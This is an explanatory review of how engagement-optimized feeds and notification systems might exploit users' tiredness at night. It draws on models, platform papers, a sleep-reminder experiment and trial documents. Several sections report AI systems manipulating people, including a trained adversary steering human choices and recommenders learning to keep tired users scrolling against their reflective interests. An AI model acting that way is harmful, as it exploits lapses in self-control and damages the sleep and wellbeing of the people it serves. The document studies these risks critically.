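With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, a person watches two items and gains 4 if p is zero. If p is 0.75, they watch five items and gain only 1. At p = 0.8, they watch six and gain nothing. Beyond that, the reflective self expects to lose by opening the app, so the person stops using it. If a platform kept raising p, sessions would get steadily longer until the user suddenly went "cold turkey", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it.

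A five-item session can also be good. If p is zero and q is 0.8, the person watches five items because they want five, and they gain 10 instead of 1. The platform can't tell these cases apart from session length alone. This is why the platform in the model does harm, even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume that it is trying to make its users happy.

The model does not include time of day, but tiredness could be represented as a rise in p at night. Such a rise is unproven, and its effect on use would depend heavily on how moreish the content already was. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of an item to the unwanted part of the session, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 adds ten items. Even a small loss of restraint could therefore keep someone much longer on a feed that is already hard to leave.

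### A worked example

An invented example shows what a system could learn if p, the chance that a user continues after each clip, rose at night. Someone uses an app once by day and once at night, and each session contains only one type of clip. In each session, the user watches an average of p/(1 − p) clips after the first, and for simplicity we count only those.

Valued clips, which the user is glad to have watched, have p = 0.80 at all hours, which gives 4 further clips. Tempting clips have p = 0.75 by day, which gives 3 further clips, and p = 0.90 at night, which gives 9. Each valued clip is worth +1 to the user, and each tempting clip is worth −0.5.

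| What the system serves | Clips watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Valued clips in both sessions | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Valued clips by day, tempting clips at night | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 |
| Tempting clips in both sessions | 3 + 9 = 12 | −1.5 − 4.5 = −6 |

A system that maximizes engagement and has the hour as an input will serve tempting clips only at night, when the user watches 9 clips if served tempting ones and 4 if served valued ones. Compared with always serving valued clips, this time-targeted exploitation increases viewing by five clips and lowers the value to the user from 8 to −0.5.

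A system with neither the hour nor a proxy for it has to treat both sessions alike. Tempting clips get more engagement overall, 12 to 8, so the system serves them by day as well, and the user ends up at −6. Hiding the hour makes the user worse off because it also removes the good daytime feed.

With other numbers, hiding the hour from the system helps. Suppose tempting clips led to 2 further clips by day and 5 at night. Their total of 7 would be less than the 8 from valued clips, so the system without the hour would serve valued clips throughout, for a value of 8. The system with the hour would still switch to tempting clips at night, for 9 clips and a value of only 1.5.

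A proxy for the hour can provide most of the benefit of a clock. With the original numbers, suppose that people scroll slowly in the opening seconds of 90 percent of night sessions and 10 percent of daytime ones. A system without the clock would then do best by serving tempting clips to slow scrollers and valued clips to everyone else. It would gain 12.4 clips on average, compared with 13 for one with the clock.

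Time-targeting can also disappear when exploitation spreads to the whole day. If tempting clips had p = 0.85 by day, they would give about 5.7 further clips, more than the 4 from valued clips. Even a system given the hour would then serve tempting clips in both sessions. The day and night feeds would look the same, although the value to the user would have fallen to about −7.3.

The example assumes that the pull of tempting clips triples at night while the pull of valued clips stays the same. The experiments on sleep and time of day didn't measure anything directly comparable, and their mostly modest results give no reason to expect such a large change.

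### When the system fails to learn the pattern

A system can discover that tempting clips do better at night only if it sometimes shows them at night. Luo and colleagues explain that if a feed underestimates a user's taste for a category, it rarely shows that category, so the user produces few responses that could correct the estimate. If updates take a lot of resources, or happen only when the evidence passes a threshold, these few responses are too weak to change anything. They call this the "inaction zone". A temporary boost can supply the missing data, as when sleep reminders led a feed to show more celebrity videos.

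The same trap could accidentally protect tired users. In the worked example, a system that started with valued clips and never tried anything else at night would stay at 8 clips. But a platform has good reason to keep experimenting, because it can't personalize well without finding out what people like.

Large platforms can also learn from much smaller effects than laboratories can detect. Suppose that tiredness raised p only from 0.80 to 0.81, which lengthens the average run from 4 clips to about 4.3. Run lengths vary so much that it would take about 2,500 sessions at each hour for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. None of the middle-of-the-night experiments in the previous section came close to that number, but a service with millions of users could collect that many sessions in minutes. So the null results from small experiments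 don't rule out an effect that a platform could learn. Learning one person's pattern is harder because, at one late session a night, 2,500 sessions would take nearly seven years. The system would therefore have to rely mostly on data from similar users.

Learning also fails if the hour affects all content alike. In the two-selves model, adding the same amount to every clip's p makes every run longer, but the clip with the highest p by day still has the highest p at night. A feed that ranks clips by expected session length would then keep the same order. The stop-signal results from patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder are a slight hint that this could happen.

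### Trained adversaries in the laboratory

Software can learn people's weak points from their behaviour alone, at least in simple games. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict how people respond in a task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated person towards a chosen outcome. They used reinforcement learning, so the adversary tried different actions and came to favour those that earned a reward. Finally, they tested it on real people recruited online.

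In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary selected which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent that equal rewards might suggest. The adversary tended to assign the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it, so people never saw those rewards.

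The closest parallel to late-night scrolling is a go/no-go task in which people had to hold back from pressing a key on 10 percent of 350 trials. The adversary could choose only when these rare trials appeared. It had no information about how the person was doing, only the trial number and how many rare trials had already appeared. It learned to place more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It did not put them all there, probably because people can stay alert for a short burst. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare trials came at random.

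The adversary used the trial number as a simple clock. It learned when people were generally worse at holding back and moved the difficult items to those moments. A feed that learned to show tempting videos late at night would do much the same.

Dezfouli and colleagues also used a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. When they rewarded the adversary for its own earnings, it returned a lot at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and gave back nothing in the last round. When they instead rewarded an equal split, the same method produced an adversary that narrowed the gap between the players' earnings.

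These experiments show that the learning is possible, but they differ from engagement training. In the go/no-go task, the researchers rewarded the adversary directly for people's mistakes. A feed's reward comes from use, so people's lapses raise that reward only if they lead to more use. The tasks were also artificial, with small payments, and none of them compared different hours of the day. On the other hand, Dezfouli and colleagues had to train against a simulated person because training directly on people would have needed too many interactions, whereas a large platform routinely records vast numbers of them.

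Simulated people are useful to an adversary only if they resemble real ones. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm against their model of human players, the model made the target choice only 58 percent of the time. Recommender researchers are now building simulated users with more psychological detail. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) gives each one a "cognitive reserve" between 0 and 1 that responds to the balance between attraction and fatigue. A recommender trained for engagement on such users might learn to exploit a low reserve, but this would carry over to real people only if the simulation accurately modeled how they tire. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues study how adversaries steer choices through rewards and propose a way to detect it.

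### Estimating what users value

A platform could avoid much of this problem if it trained on what people value instead of what they do. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls for asking people about their considered preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise suggest surveys, including questions about how much of their time on a platform people regret. They note that surveys yield far less data than viewing logs, and propose using surveys to learn where longer sessions go with greater satisfaction and relying on engagement only there. For tired users, the surveys would have to cover the late hours separately, because high average satisfaction could hide regret about late-night use.

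Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, try to separate value from temptation by combining people's choices with their ratings. In their model, a person picks the option with the highest

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Enrichment is the value the person gets from an item, temptation is its immediate appeal, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of each. Ratings follow the same formula with a higher λ, because people usually think more when they rate a film than when they pick one. An item that people often choose but rate poorly is therefore probably high in temptation.

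The model gives each user a fixed λ, but a lower λ at night could change what they choose. Suppose a documentary has enrichment 8 and temptation 2, while a prank video has enrichment 2 and temptation 9. At λ = 0.6, the documentary scores higher, 5.6 to 4.8. At λ = 0.4, the prank video scores higher, 6.2 to 4.4. A system that learned only from choices would register a change in taste, though ratings could show that the person still valued the documentary more.

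Anwar and colleagues found that their method gave simulated users more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks or ratings alone. They also tested it with real ratings from MovieLens, a site where people rate films, but they had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a live feed.

Their model also accounts for what people would do off the platform. Adding one very tempting item can harm a user by crowding out something better, including something offline. At 2 a.m., the offline alternative is often sleep. When the alternative is better than anything on the platform, the best recommendation may be something dull or nothing at all.

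Return visits offer a different clue. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that an impulsive session makes someone more likely to come back soon, but that this effect fades quickly, while a valuable session has a longer-lasting effect. Their model adds both effects to a base rate of visits:

return rate = base rate + fast-fading impulsive effects + slow-fading value effects

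The researchers, who all worked at Meta, proved that under certain assumptions a system can recover the effects of both impulse and value from the times of people's visits. They confirmed this with synthetic data. When they made impulse and value fade at the same speed, the estimates of what the user valued became very inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues list time-of-day effects among their model's limitations, and this is a serious one for late-night use. If someone opens an app every night at midnight out of habit, a model with a constant base rate might count each return as evidence that the previous night's session had lasting value. The researchers suggest letting the base rate vary over time. That would help with regular daily rhythms, but it wouldn't show whether the person was glad to have a midnight habit.

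Users can also try to teach the system what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and whose impulsive self determines for how long. The user can discourage tempting items by refusing them so often that they produce less engagement than the alternative. With the night-time numbers from the worked example, 9 clips against 4, the user would have to refuse more than five times in nine. Refusing requires a sacrifice now for a later benefit, so users who don't plan far enough ahead end up following the algorithm's goal instead. Shirali finds that a small deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes steering much easier. But if tired people are less likely to make that effort, the system will get fewer corrections during the hours when corrections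 would be most useful.

### Short-term and long-term goals

A system trained to maximize tonight's watch time is rewarded for keeping a tired user up, regardless of the effect on tomorrow's use. Training it to maximize long-term use may weaken that incentive. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) models interest as a resource that use depletes and rest restores, much as overhunting depletes a population of prey. Its system learns when to suggest a break instead of another item in order to maximize long-term use. In tests that combined real ratings with simulated behaviour, it did better than systems that optimized only immediate engagement.

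However, Saig and Rosenfeld's equations imply that breaks raise long-run use only if β, the strength with which recommendations sustain the habit of using the app, is more than twice α, the rate at which that habit fades. Such a system might learn to suggest stopping at 1 a.m. if a late binge left people uninterested the next day, but its training would not encourage this if they came back as keen as ever, however badly they had slept.

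The risk that users will quit is also only a weak limit. Suppose the person in the worked example would leave if the average value of a day's use fell below zero. The system could keep them by serving valued clips on one night in 17. Their average value would then be zero, and they would watch 12.7 clips a day, down from 13. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a similar result: when only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. A system that didn't know the hour would have to serve valued clips in three sessions out of seven to keep the same user. The user would get zero value either way, so hiding the hour from the system would no longer make them worse off, though it would reduce the platform's engagement somewhat.

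This limit also depends on people noticing when an app is bad for them and being able to leave. If late-night sessions build a habit, a retention goal can make the exploitation worse. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could gain daily users by making sessions so engaging that people keep coming back on impulse. A system trained on next-day returns would count a midnight session the user regretted as a success if the user came back the following midnight. The same problem could affect chatbots whose developers train them on user feedback. Much of the harm to the user, such as a bad morning at work, would never appear in the platform's data.

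## What social and short-video feeds do with the time of day

Several large platforms use the time of day to help choose what to show people. Their engineers and help pages describe this openly, usually as a way to match tastes that change during the day. It is unknown whether these feeds also profit from users being tired, because the published tests measure how much people use the feeds, not whether they regret it. The most informative evidence comes from an experiment in which showing people videos that urged them to go to bed made them watch for longer.

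### Platforms that use the hour

Luo and colleagues describe the ranking system of one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends about 1.8 hours in the app. The system scores each video by a weighted sum of predicted engagement (viewing time, likes and shares), much like the formula shown earlier, and its inputs include location, season and time of day.

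YouTube tells video creators that its system considers "device, time of day, and past habits" when ranking videos for a viewer. YouTube gave a harmless example in an earlier explanation, saying that the viewer's country and the time of day help it show relevant local news. But YouTube's published list of primary signals leaves out the time of day, so a platform may use the hour even if a public list doesn't mention it.

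Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* and *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* do not list the hour as a signal, but each covers only some of the signals in use, so the same caution applies. They do list possible proxies for tiredness, such as how long someone has been watching reels recently and how many they have viewed in 12 hours. Facebook also predicts how likely a person is to move on to the next reel after watching one, which is close to p, the chance of continuing in the worked example of tired users.

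*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ranks advertisements on Facebook's feed and Reels. The system's inputs include the time and a timestamped history of the person's actions. The researchers used a simplified version of the model to see how much weight it gave to each past action. Recent actions got the most weight, but the weight also jumped for actions 24 hours earlier and at further 24-hour intervals. At 1 a.m., for example, the model would give extra weight to what the person had done around 1 a.m. on previous nights.

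Xiong and colleagues infer that people tend to have recurring interests and habits at similar times of day, but their model predicts clicks on ads and later actions such as purchases, so it doesn't show how Meta ranks ordinary posts at night.

### A taste profile for each hour

In *Interest Clock*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the fullest public account of how a feed can learn a person's daily pattern. They are engineers at Douyin Music, an app from the Chinese company ByteDance with more than 10 million daily users. They explain that simply giving a model the hour can work badly because their system trains continuously, so all the newest examples come from the same time of day. The model adjusts to that hour and loses what it had learned about the others.

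Their solution gives each listener a separate profile for each of the 24 hours. To build the profile for 1 a.m., the system takes what the person played between 1 and 2 a.m. over the past 30 days and scores each genre, mood and language:

score = α × likes + β × finished songs − γ × skips − ω × dislikes

The Greek letters are weights that the engineers choose. The three highest-scoring genres, moods and languages make up the profile. The system then blends the profiles of neighbouring hours using a bell curve, because tastes don't change abruptly on the hour. At 1 a.m., about 88 percent of the weight falls on the profiles for midnight, 1 a.m. and 2 a.m.

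Zhu and colleagues compared users of the new version with users of the old one for more than a month. The new version increased the number of days people used the app by 0.509 percent and the time they spent in it by 0.758 percent. These gains are small but commercially valuable, since a typical improvement to the app's algorithms adds about 0.05 percent to active days and 0.1 percent to time spent.

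Sad songs also made up a larger share of what the app showed between midnight and 8 a.m. than between noon and 8 p.m. The engineers take this as evidence that preferences change over the day. The app is clearly adapting to the time of day, but the usage figures aren't enough to tell whether it is also exploiting listeners. A sad song at 3 a.m. might comfort a listener, or keep them awake and make them feel worse.

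*Long-Term Interest Clock* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that searches up to ten thousand of a listener's past actions and picks the 100 most relevant to the candidate song and the current time of day. In a live test, active days rose by another 0.122 percent and dislikes fell by 0.683 percent. Fewer dislikes suggest that people preferred the songs at the time, although someone can enjoy a song at 2 a.m. and still regret the lost sleep.

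The researchers also tested how well different models could predict which songs people would finish. They paired finished songs with unfinished ones and checked how often each model scored the finished song higher. A model with no information about time did so in 66.4 percent of pairs. Adding only the hour gave 66.3 percent, while the new method, which uses what each person did at that hour, gave 67.2 percent. If low-control windows differ between people, as the research on chronotype suggests, this kind of method could find them.

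What people watch or read can also change over the day because different people are online at different times. *Temporal and Content Coupling Analysis of Social Media User Behavior* (2026) grouped news readers by their interests and found that those who preferred entertainment clicked most in the afternoon and evening, while those who wanted the latest news were more active in the early morning and afternoon. A platform could therefore show more entertainment in the evening even if no individual's taste changed during the day.

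### The sleep-reminder experiment

The short-video platform that Luo and colleagues studied ran its sleep campaign from April 29 to May 6, 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, as if speaking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. The company presented the campaign as a social responsibility project but also used it as an experiment, randomly assigning 10 percent of its registered users to a treatment group and leaving the other 90 percent as controls.

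For people in the treatment group, the system gave each sleep reminder a higher score between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

Here b is a fixed bonus whose size the platform did not reveal. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and it ended for each user once a reminder had appeared. All other videos kept their normal scores. For a typical user, the campaign therefore directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos they received in a day.

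Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who had used the app on the first day, half from each group. People were assigned to the groups at random, and the two groups' use in the week before the campaign was almost identical, so the boost is the likely cause of any clear difference that appeared afterwards.

During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75 percent more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18 percent more overall. The gap shrank after the boost ended but did not close. The table shows a separate week-by-week analysis, which gives slightly lower figures for the campaign.

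| Period | Extra use, 1–5 a.m. | Extra use, whole day |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| Week 1 after | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Week 4 after | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Week 8 after | 3.6% | No clear difference |

These figures average over everyone in the treatment group, but only about 18.5 percent of them received a reminder. In the control group, 2.3 percent did, because people could still come across the videos in the ordinary way. If the boost affected only people who received a reminder because of it, the whole effect must come from the difference of 16.2 percentage points. Dividing the average effects by that share implies that the boost increased these people's night use by about 93 percent and their overall use by 13.5 percent.

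The 93 percent figure compares the extra night use with an average for the whole sample, and about a third of that sample never opened the app at night during the campaign. The people who received a reminder because of the boost were all night users, so their night use probably started well above that average and rose by less than 93 percent.

The 68,520 users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. served as a placebo test, because the boost could not have reached them. Among them, the treatment and control groups were about equally likely to receive a reminder and spent about the same time in the app, which makes it less likely that a fault in the experiment produced the main result. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking did not control, didn't change in the full sample either.

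A second version of the placebo test used people who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign. Some of them opened it at night during the campaign, and those in the treatment group had about 2 percent less night use than those in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the reminders may have worked as intended on a few people who didn't usually stay up.

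The mix of videos also changed, and the change lasted for the eight weeks after the campaign. Compared with the control group, the treatment group's share of recommendations was 3.9 percent higher for games, 3.0 percent higher for astrology and 2.5 percent higher for anime. It was 2.4 percent lower for books, 1.8 percent lower for cars and 1.3 percent lower for current affairs. These are relative changes in small shares. Games, for instance, rose from 3.92 percent of recommendations to about 4.07 percent.

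Some of this shift could have occurred even if the feed at each hour stayed the same. If the feed always contains more games at night, people who watch more at night will see more games over the whole day. But this probably explains little of the shift. If a tenth of all viewing was normally at night, games would need to be about 12 percentage points more common at night than by day to explain the increase during the campaign.

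### Two explanations for the extra viewing

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign moved the feed out of the inaction zone described earlier, where it had been underestimating how much some people liked celebrity videos. In their model, the platform changes its recommendations only if

ω × |θ − m| > Δ

Here m is the platform's estimate of a group's taste for a type of video, θ is the group's true taste, ω is the weight of the new data, and Δ is the smallest change worth making. Suppose m is 0.1, θ is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1. Ordinary viewing might supply so little information that ω is only 0.1. The estimate would move by 0.04, which is too little to change the recommendations. If the campaign raised ω to 0.5, the estimate would move by 0.2, and the platform would start recommending more of these videos. It would keep doing so after the boost ended because the new estimate would remain.

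Even so, the platform may have learned from people when their self-control was low. The boost operated only between 1 and 5 a.m., so the people who responded to it were awake when they would normally be asleep. Perhaps they watched a celebrity clip, and whatever came after it, because they were too tired to stop. The system would record that as a taste for such videos. The model can't represent a difference between night and day because θ is a single number that applies at all hours. If the true taste were 0.5 at night and 0.1 by day, the responses at night would lead to the same update.

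The change in content offers some support for the first explanation. Before the campaign, some types of video were especially common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity entertainment. These types gained the most afterwards, and chance is very unlikely to explain the pattern. But celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6 percent in the later weeks, far less than games. Luo and colleagues also note that its share rose most among people who had previously received a moderate amount of it, about whom the platform had the most left to learn, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

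The evidence for the second explanation is also mixed. The shift from books and current affairs towards games and anime looks like what a feed might learn from people with little self-control. But health and fitness videos also gained, and dance and music declined. Nobody asked users which types they found tempting, so sorting the categories by temptation is mostly guesswork.

People also became more likely to watch the videos the feed recommended, in almost every category. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. But the figures cover the whole day, and the treatment group did more of its viewing at night. If tired people skip fewer videos, that alone would raise the average.

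The experiment doesn't settle the question. Every boost took place at night, so no group received the same celebrity videos in the afternoon. If the taste was real at all hours, an afternoon boost should have increased viewing too. The content analysis also combined each user's viewing over the whole day, so it doesn't show whether the additional games appeared mostly at 2 a.m. or were spread evenly. The published figures for use don't separate out the daytime either. After week 6, the treatment group's night use was still clearly higher, but its total use was not. The lasting effect may have been confined to the night, or a small increase may have been too hard to detect in a whole day's use.

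Both explanations could be true. The system may have found videos that people like, and those people may still have wished the next morning that they had gone to bed. The experiment measured time spent and videos watched, and the paper leaves the effect on users' welfare as an open question. None of the platform studies described here compares the share of videos that people regret watching at 2 a.m. with the share at 2 p.m.

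The result is still a reason for caution about well-meant changes to a feed. The platform tried to reduce late-night use, and its system kept learning from the responses after the campaign ended. That learning may also have affected the control group, because the recommender trains partly on data from all users. In that case, the measured differences would understate the full effect.

### Company documents about sleep and young users

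In 2026, trials in the United States made internal documents from social media companies public. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. blamed Instagram and YouTube for years of mental health struggles. Meta and Google denied the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Boss Grilled at Trial Over Profit Versus Youth Safety* (2026). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, according to ABA Journal's *Plaintiff testifies about addiction in trial against social media companies*.

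According to the Daily Journal, K.G.M.'s lawyer showed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, an internal "youth empathy" document that described disrupted sleep as one of the "known negative effects" of increased screen time. The document is evidence that someone at Meta regarded lost sleep as an established harm, but it isn't a court finding that Instagram caused that harm. Because it concerns screen time in general, it also doesn't show that the feed works differently at night. According to Education Week (2026), Zuckerberg testified that existing research had not proved that social media harms mental health.

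Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use", which he defined as "using something more than you feel good about". Egypt Independent quotes his example of someone casually claiming to be addicted to a Netflix show after bingeing it late one night. His definition of problematic use is close to the idea of regretted use, and a person can regret much of their use without being addicted.

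Other documents concern the companies' design and goals in general. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* reports that TikTok's own documents said its design reduces users' agency and produces a "slot machine effect". The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports that the evidence in a separate case, which several states brought against Meta in Oakland, included a 2016 email describing Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". These documents support the claim that the companies valued use for its own sake, which could lead to exploiting users equally at all hours. They don't show that anyone targeted the hours when teenagers were tired. The companies have said that the documents give a misleading picture of their platforms and safety work.

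An older document, a leaked Facebook memo, comes closer to Calo's worry about vulnerable moments. *The Australian* reported in May 2017 that the memo covered young people in Australia and New Zealand, some only 14. According to the newspaper, the memo said Facebook could work out from their posts, photos and other activity when they felt "stressed", "insecure" or "worthless". It also described how their moods changed over the week. An advertiser with that information could, in principle, show them ads on the days when they felt worst.

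Facebook called the report misleading. It said it did not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state, and that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also said that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. The memo is therefore evidence that Facebook had studied when young people felt vulnerable, but not that it sold access to those moments or that its feed responded to them.

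## How apps choose when to send a notification

Notifications are the most direct way for an app to reach people when their self-control is low, because the app chooses when to send them, whereas a feed can rank videos only for someone who has already opened the app. If a late hour makes someone more responsive, that could be enough to shift messages to that hour, even if the effect is the same for every message. Several companies have described systems that learn when each user is likely to respond. Their tests don't show whether people also find it hardest to resist at those times, and the systems differ in how strongly they would favour a user's late nights.

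### From candidate message to sending rule

A message from a friend has to go out at once, but news of a colleague's work anniversary can wait for hours or days. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis*, describe how LinkedIn, the professional networking site, timed these less urgent notifications:

1. A filter drops messages that the user is unlikely to click and puts the rest in a queue.
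2. Every four hours, a model predicts how likely the user is to visit in the next four hours, with and without a notification.
3. The system sends a notification if it would raise that chance by enough. Otherwise, the message waits for the next check.

The rule for "enough" is

[P(visit if sent) − P(visit if not sent)] / P(visit if not sent) > κ

where κ is a threshold that the engineers tune. In a week-long test, this rule produced 1.86 percent more sessions than sending each message as soon as it was ready.

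The model's listed inputs include the time of the user's last visit, their visits and notifications over the past week, and the number of unseen notifications shown on the app's icon. They don't include the hour of the day, so the system would not directly learn that someone responds best at 1 a.m. It mainly learns to space messages out, because the predicted gain grows with the time since the last notification or visit.

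Even if the system took the hour as an input, it might not choose 1 a.m. Suppose a night owl has a 60 percent chance of visiting in the four hours after 1 a.m. without a notification and a 66 percent chance with one. In the four hours after 1 p.m., the chances are 10 and 15 percent. LinkedIn's rule uses the relative gain, which is 10 percent at night and 50 percent in the afternoon, so it favours the afternoon. A rule based on percentage-point gains would favour the night, by 6 points to 5. LinkedIn's rule therefore gives less weight to people who would have visited anyway, and would give more to someone who had put the phone down for the night but would pick it up again for a notification.

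### Learning from a sequence of decisions

A threshold rule judges each notification separately, although one sent now can affect how people respond to later ones. To account for this, Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, trained a system on a week of logged decisions, some of which LinkedIn had made at random so that the data would cover more possibilities. The system estimates the total future reward from sending now and from waiting, and picks the higher:

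total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is 1 if the user visits before the next check and 0 otherwise. The number γ, which is at most 1, sets the weight given to later visits. Compared with the threshold rule, the new system increased sessions by 0.30 percent and sent 3.49 percent fewer notifications.

The researchers again don't list the hour among the live system's inputs, though they name only the important ones. Their simulated version included the time since the start of the week, so the method can take the hour into account. If it did, it would send a notification at 1 a.m. if that led to the most visits overall, because a visit earns the same reward at any hour. Lost sleep would count against sending only if it made the person visit less later.

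### A click rate for every part of the day

The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou has tested a system called the Temporal Interaction Model, which divides the day into equal slots and predicts how likely a user is to click a notification in each (Yang, Ji and colleagues, *TIM*, 2024). Its inputs include the notifications the person received and clicked in each slot on previous days, how long they used the app, and whether the day is a workday.

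The system then divides a daily quota of q notifications between the slots. If pᵢ is the predicted click rate in slot i and nᵢ the number of notifications sent in it, the aim is to maximize

Σ pᵢnᵢ − λ Σ nᵢ²

The first part is the expected number of clicks. On its own, it would put the whole quota into the best slot. The second part penalizes crowding, with λ setting the size of the penalty. For a convenient choice of λ, the solution is simply to send in proportion to the click rate:

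nᵢ = q × pᵢ / Σp

Suppose someone has a quota of ten notifications a day, and their click rate is 10 percent at 1 a.m. and 2 percent in each of the other 23 hours. The system would send an average of 1.8 notifications at 1 a.m. and fewer than 0.4 in each other hour, whereas an even schedule would send about 0.4 every hour. Of the systems here, this one most clearly moves messages towards a user's late nights, although its published rule applies the same way at 1 a.m. as at 1 p.m.

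In a live test, the system raised the click rate by 1.217 percent and the number of daily users by 0.1 percent, compared with spreading notifications evenly. In another group, timing notifications by the overall click pattern instead of each user's own raised the click rate by only 0.437 percent and did not clearly change the number of daily users. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning individual patterns.

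### The pressure of a daily target

Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app with more than a billion users, used to plan each person's notifications before the day began. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that chooses when to next consider sending a user a notification, up to 24 hours ahead, and decides at that time whether to send one. Its inputs include the current time and the time of the last notification. It receives a reward when an inactive user becomes active and a penalty when someone switches notifications off. In a 14-day test, it increased users' active days by 0.2843 percent, and 1.9089 percent fewer people switched notifications off.

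The reward counts only the first time a user becomes active in the period, which the researchers suggest might be a day. So if a normally active person hasn't opened the app by evening, the system has little time left to gain that day's visit. The new system increased notifications to these people most in the evening. It sent fewer evening notifications to people who rarely used the app, because they were unlikely to respond.

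If the day ends at midnight, this pressure should be strongest late in the evening and ease soon after midnight, when the system has a full day to get another visit. Messaging someone who responds only at 1 a.m. could still bring a reward. But someone who had already opened the app unprompted at 1 a.m. would count as active, so notifying them later that day would bring no reward.

### Duolingo's reminders

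Duolingo, the language-learning app, uses different methods to choose the wording and timing of its reminders. For the wording, Duolingo's *hi its duo the ai behind the meme* describes a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between the same options and gradually favours those that most often lead to a completed lesson. The company analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. It compares each message only with others sent to similar learners, because people with long streaks often practise whatever the message. The algorithm also avoids messages the learner has seen recently. Duolingo reports that more learners completed lessons, and did so more often, but gives no percentage.

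This algorithm chooses the message but not the hour, so a user who responded most at 1 a.m. would affect only which messages it selects most often. The timing follows a much simpler rule. According to *Behind the product*, Podcasts Distilled's summary of an interview with Duolingo's retention lead, the app sends a reminder 23.5 hours after the person's last session. Someone who practises at 1 a.m. would therefore get the next reminder at 12:30 a.m., even though no model had predicted that they would respond then. If they practised immediately each time, the reminders would come half an hour earlier every day and reach 8 p.m. after ten days.

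The 23.5-hour rule worked better than reminders at times users had chosen. This is a good commercial reason to time reminders by users' past behaviour, but someone who asks for a reminder at 7 p.m. and then practises at 1 a.m. may have meant to stop practising so late. The time they chose is probably better evidence of what they want on reflection.

Duolingo also sends a "streak saver" at around 10 p.m. to people who haven't practised that day. A streak is the number of days in a row on which someone has done a lesson, and Lenny's Newsletter's *Behind the product* (2024) reports that more than 9 million users had streaks of over a year. As on Douyin, a daily target makes late evening a valuable time for the company to reach users. They may welcome the reminder, since a lesson can take five minutes and many of them care about their streaks, but Duolingo is still deliberately using the possible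 loss of a streak to get their attention near bedtime.

### Limits on notifications

Companies limit notifications because people who get too many may ignore them or switch them off, so a limit can serve the company as well as the user. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a daily limit at Twitter and a measure called "reachability", the number of users who leave notifications on. The paper's best system sent 5.79 percent fewer notifications than the old one, while users opened a larger share of them and the number of daily users rose by 0.20 percent.

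Other systems have similar limits. Kuaishou has its daily quota and checks whether more people switch notifications off, a rate that did not clearly change in the test of its timing model. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a later LinkedIn system that subtracts a penalty for notification volume from the rewards for clicks and visits. At Duolingo, the engineer Cailyn Hansen reports that keeping non-urgent notifications at least 30 minutes apart increased the number of daily users. When people leave, Duolingo sends them daily reminders for at most seven days, according to Podcast Addict's *How to Time Reactivation Campaigns for Maximum Impact*.

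Douyin's new system blocks notifications for a fixed period after it sends one or someone uses the app, but these periods last minutes, not hours. Its designers also dropped the predefined delivery windows of earlier systems. Those windows could have prevented messages at night, although Zhang and colleagues don't say whether Douyin's did.

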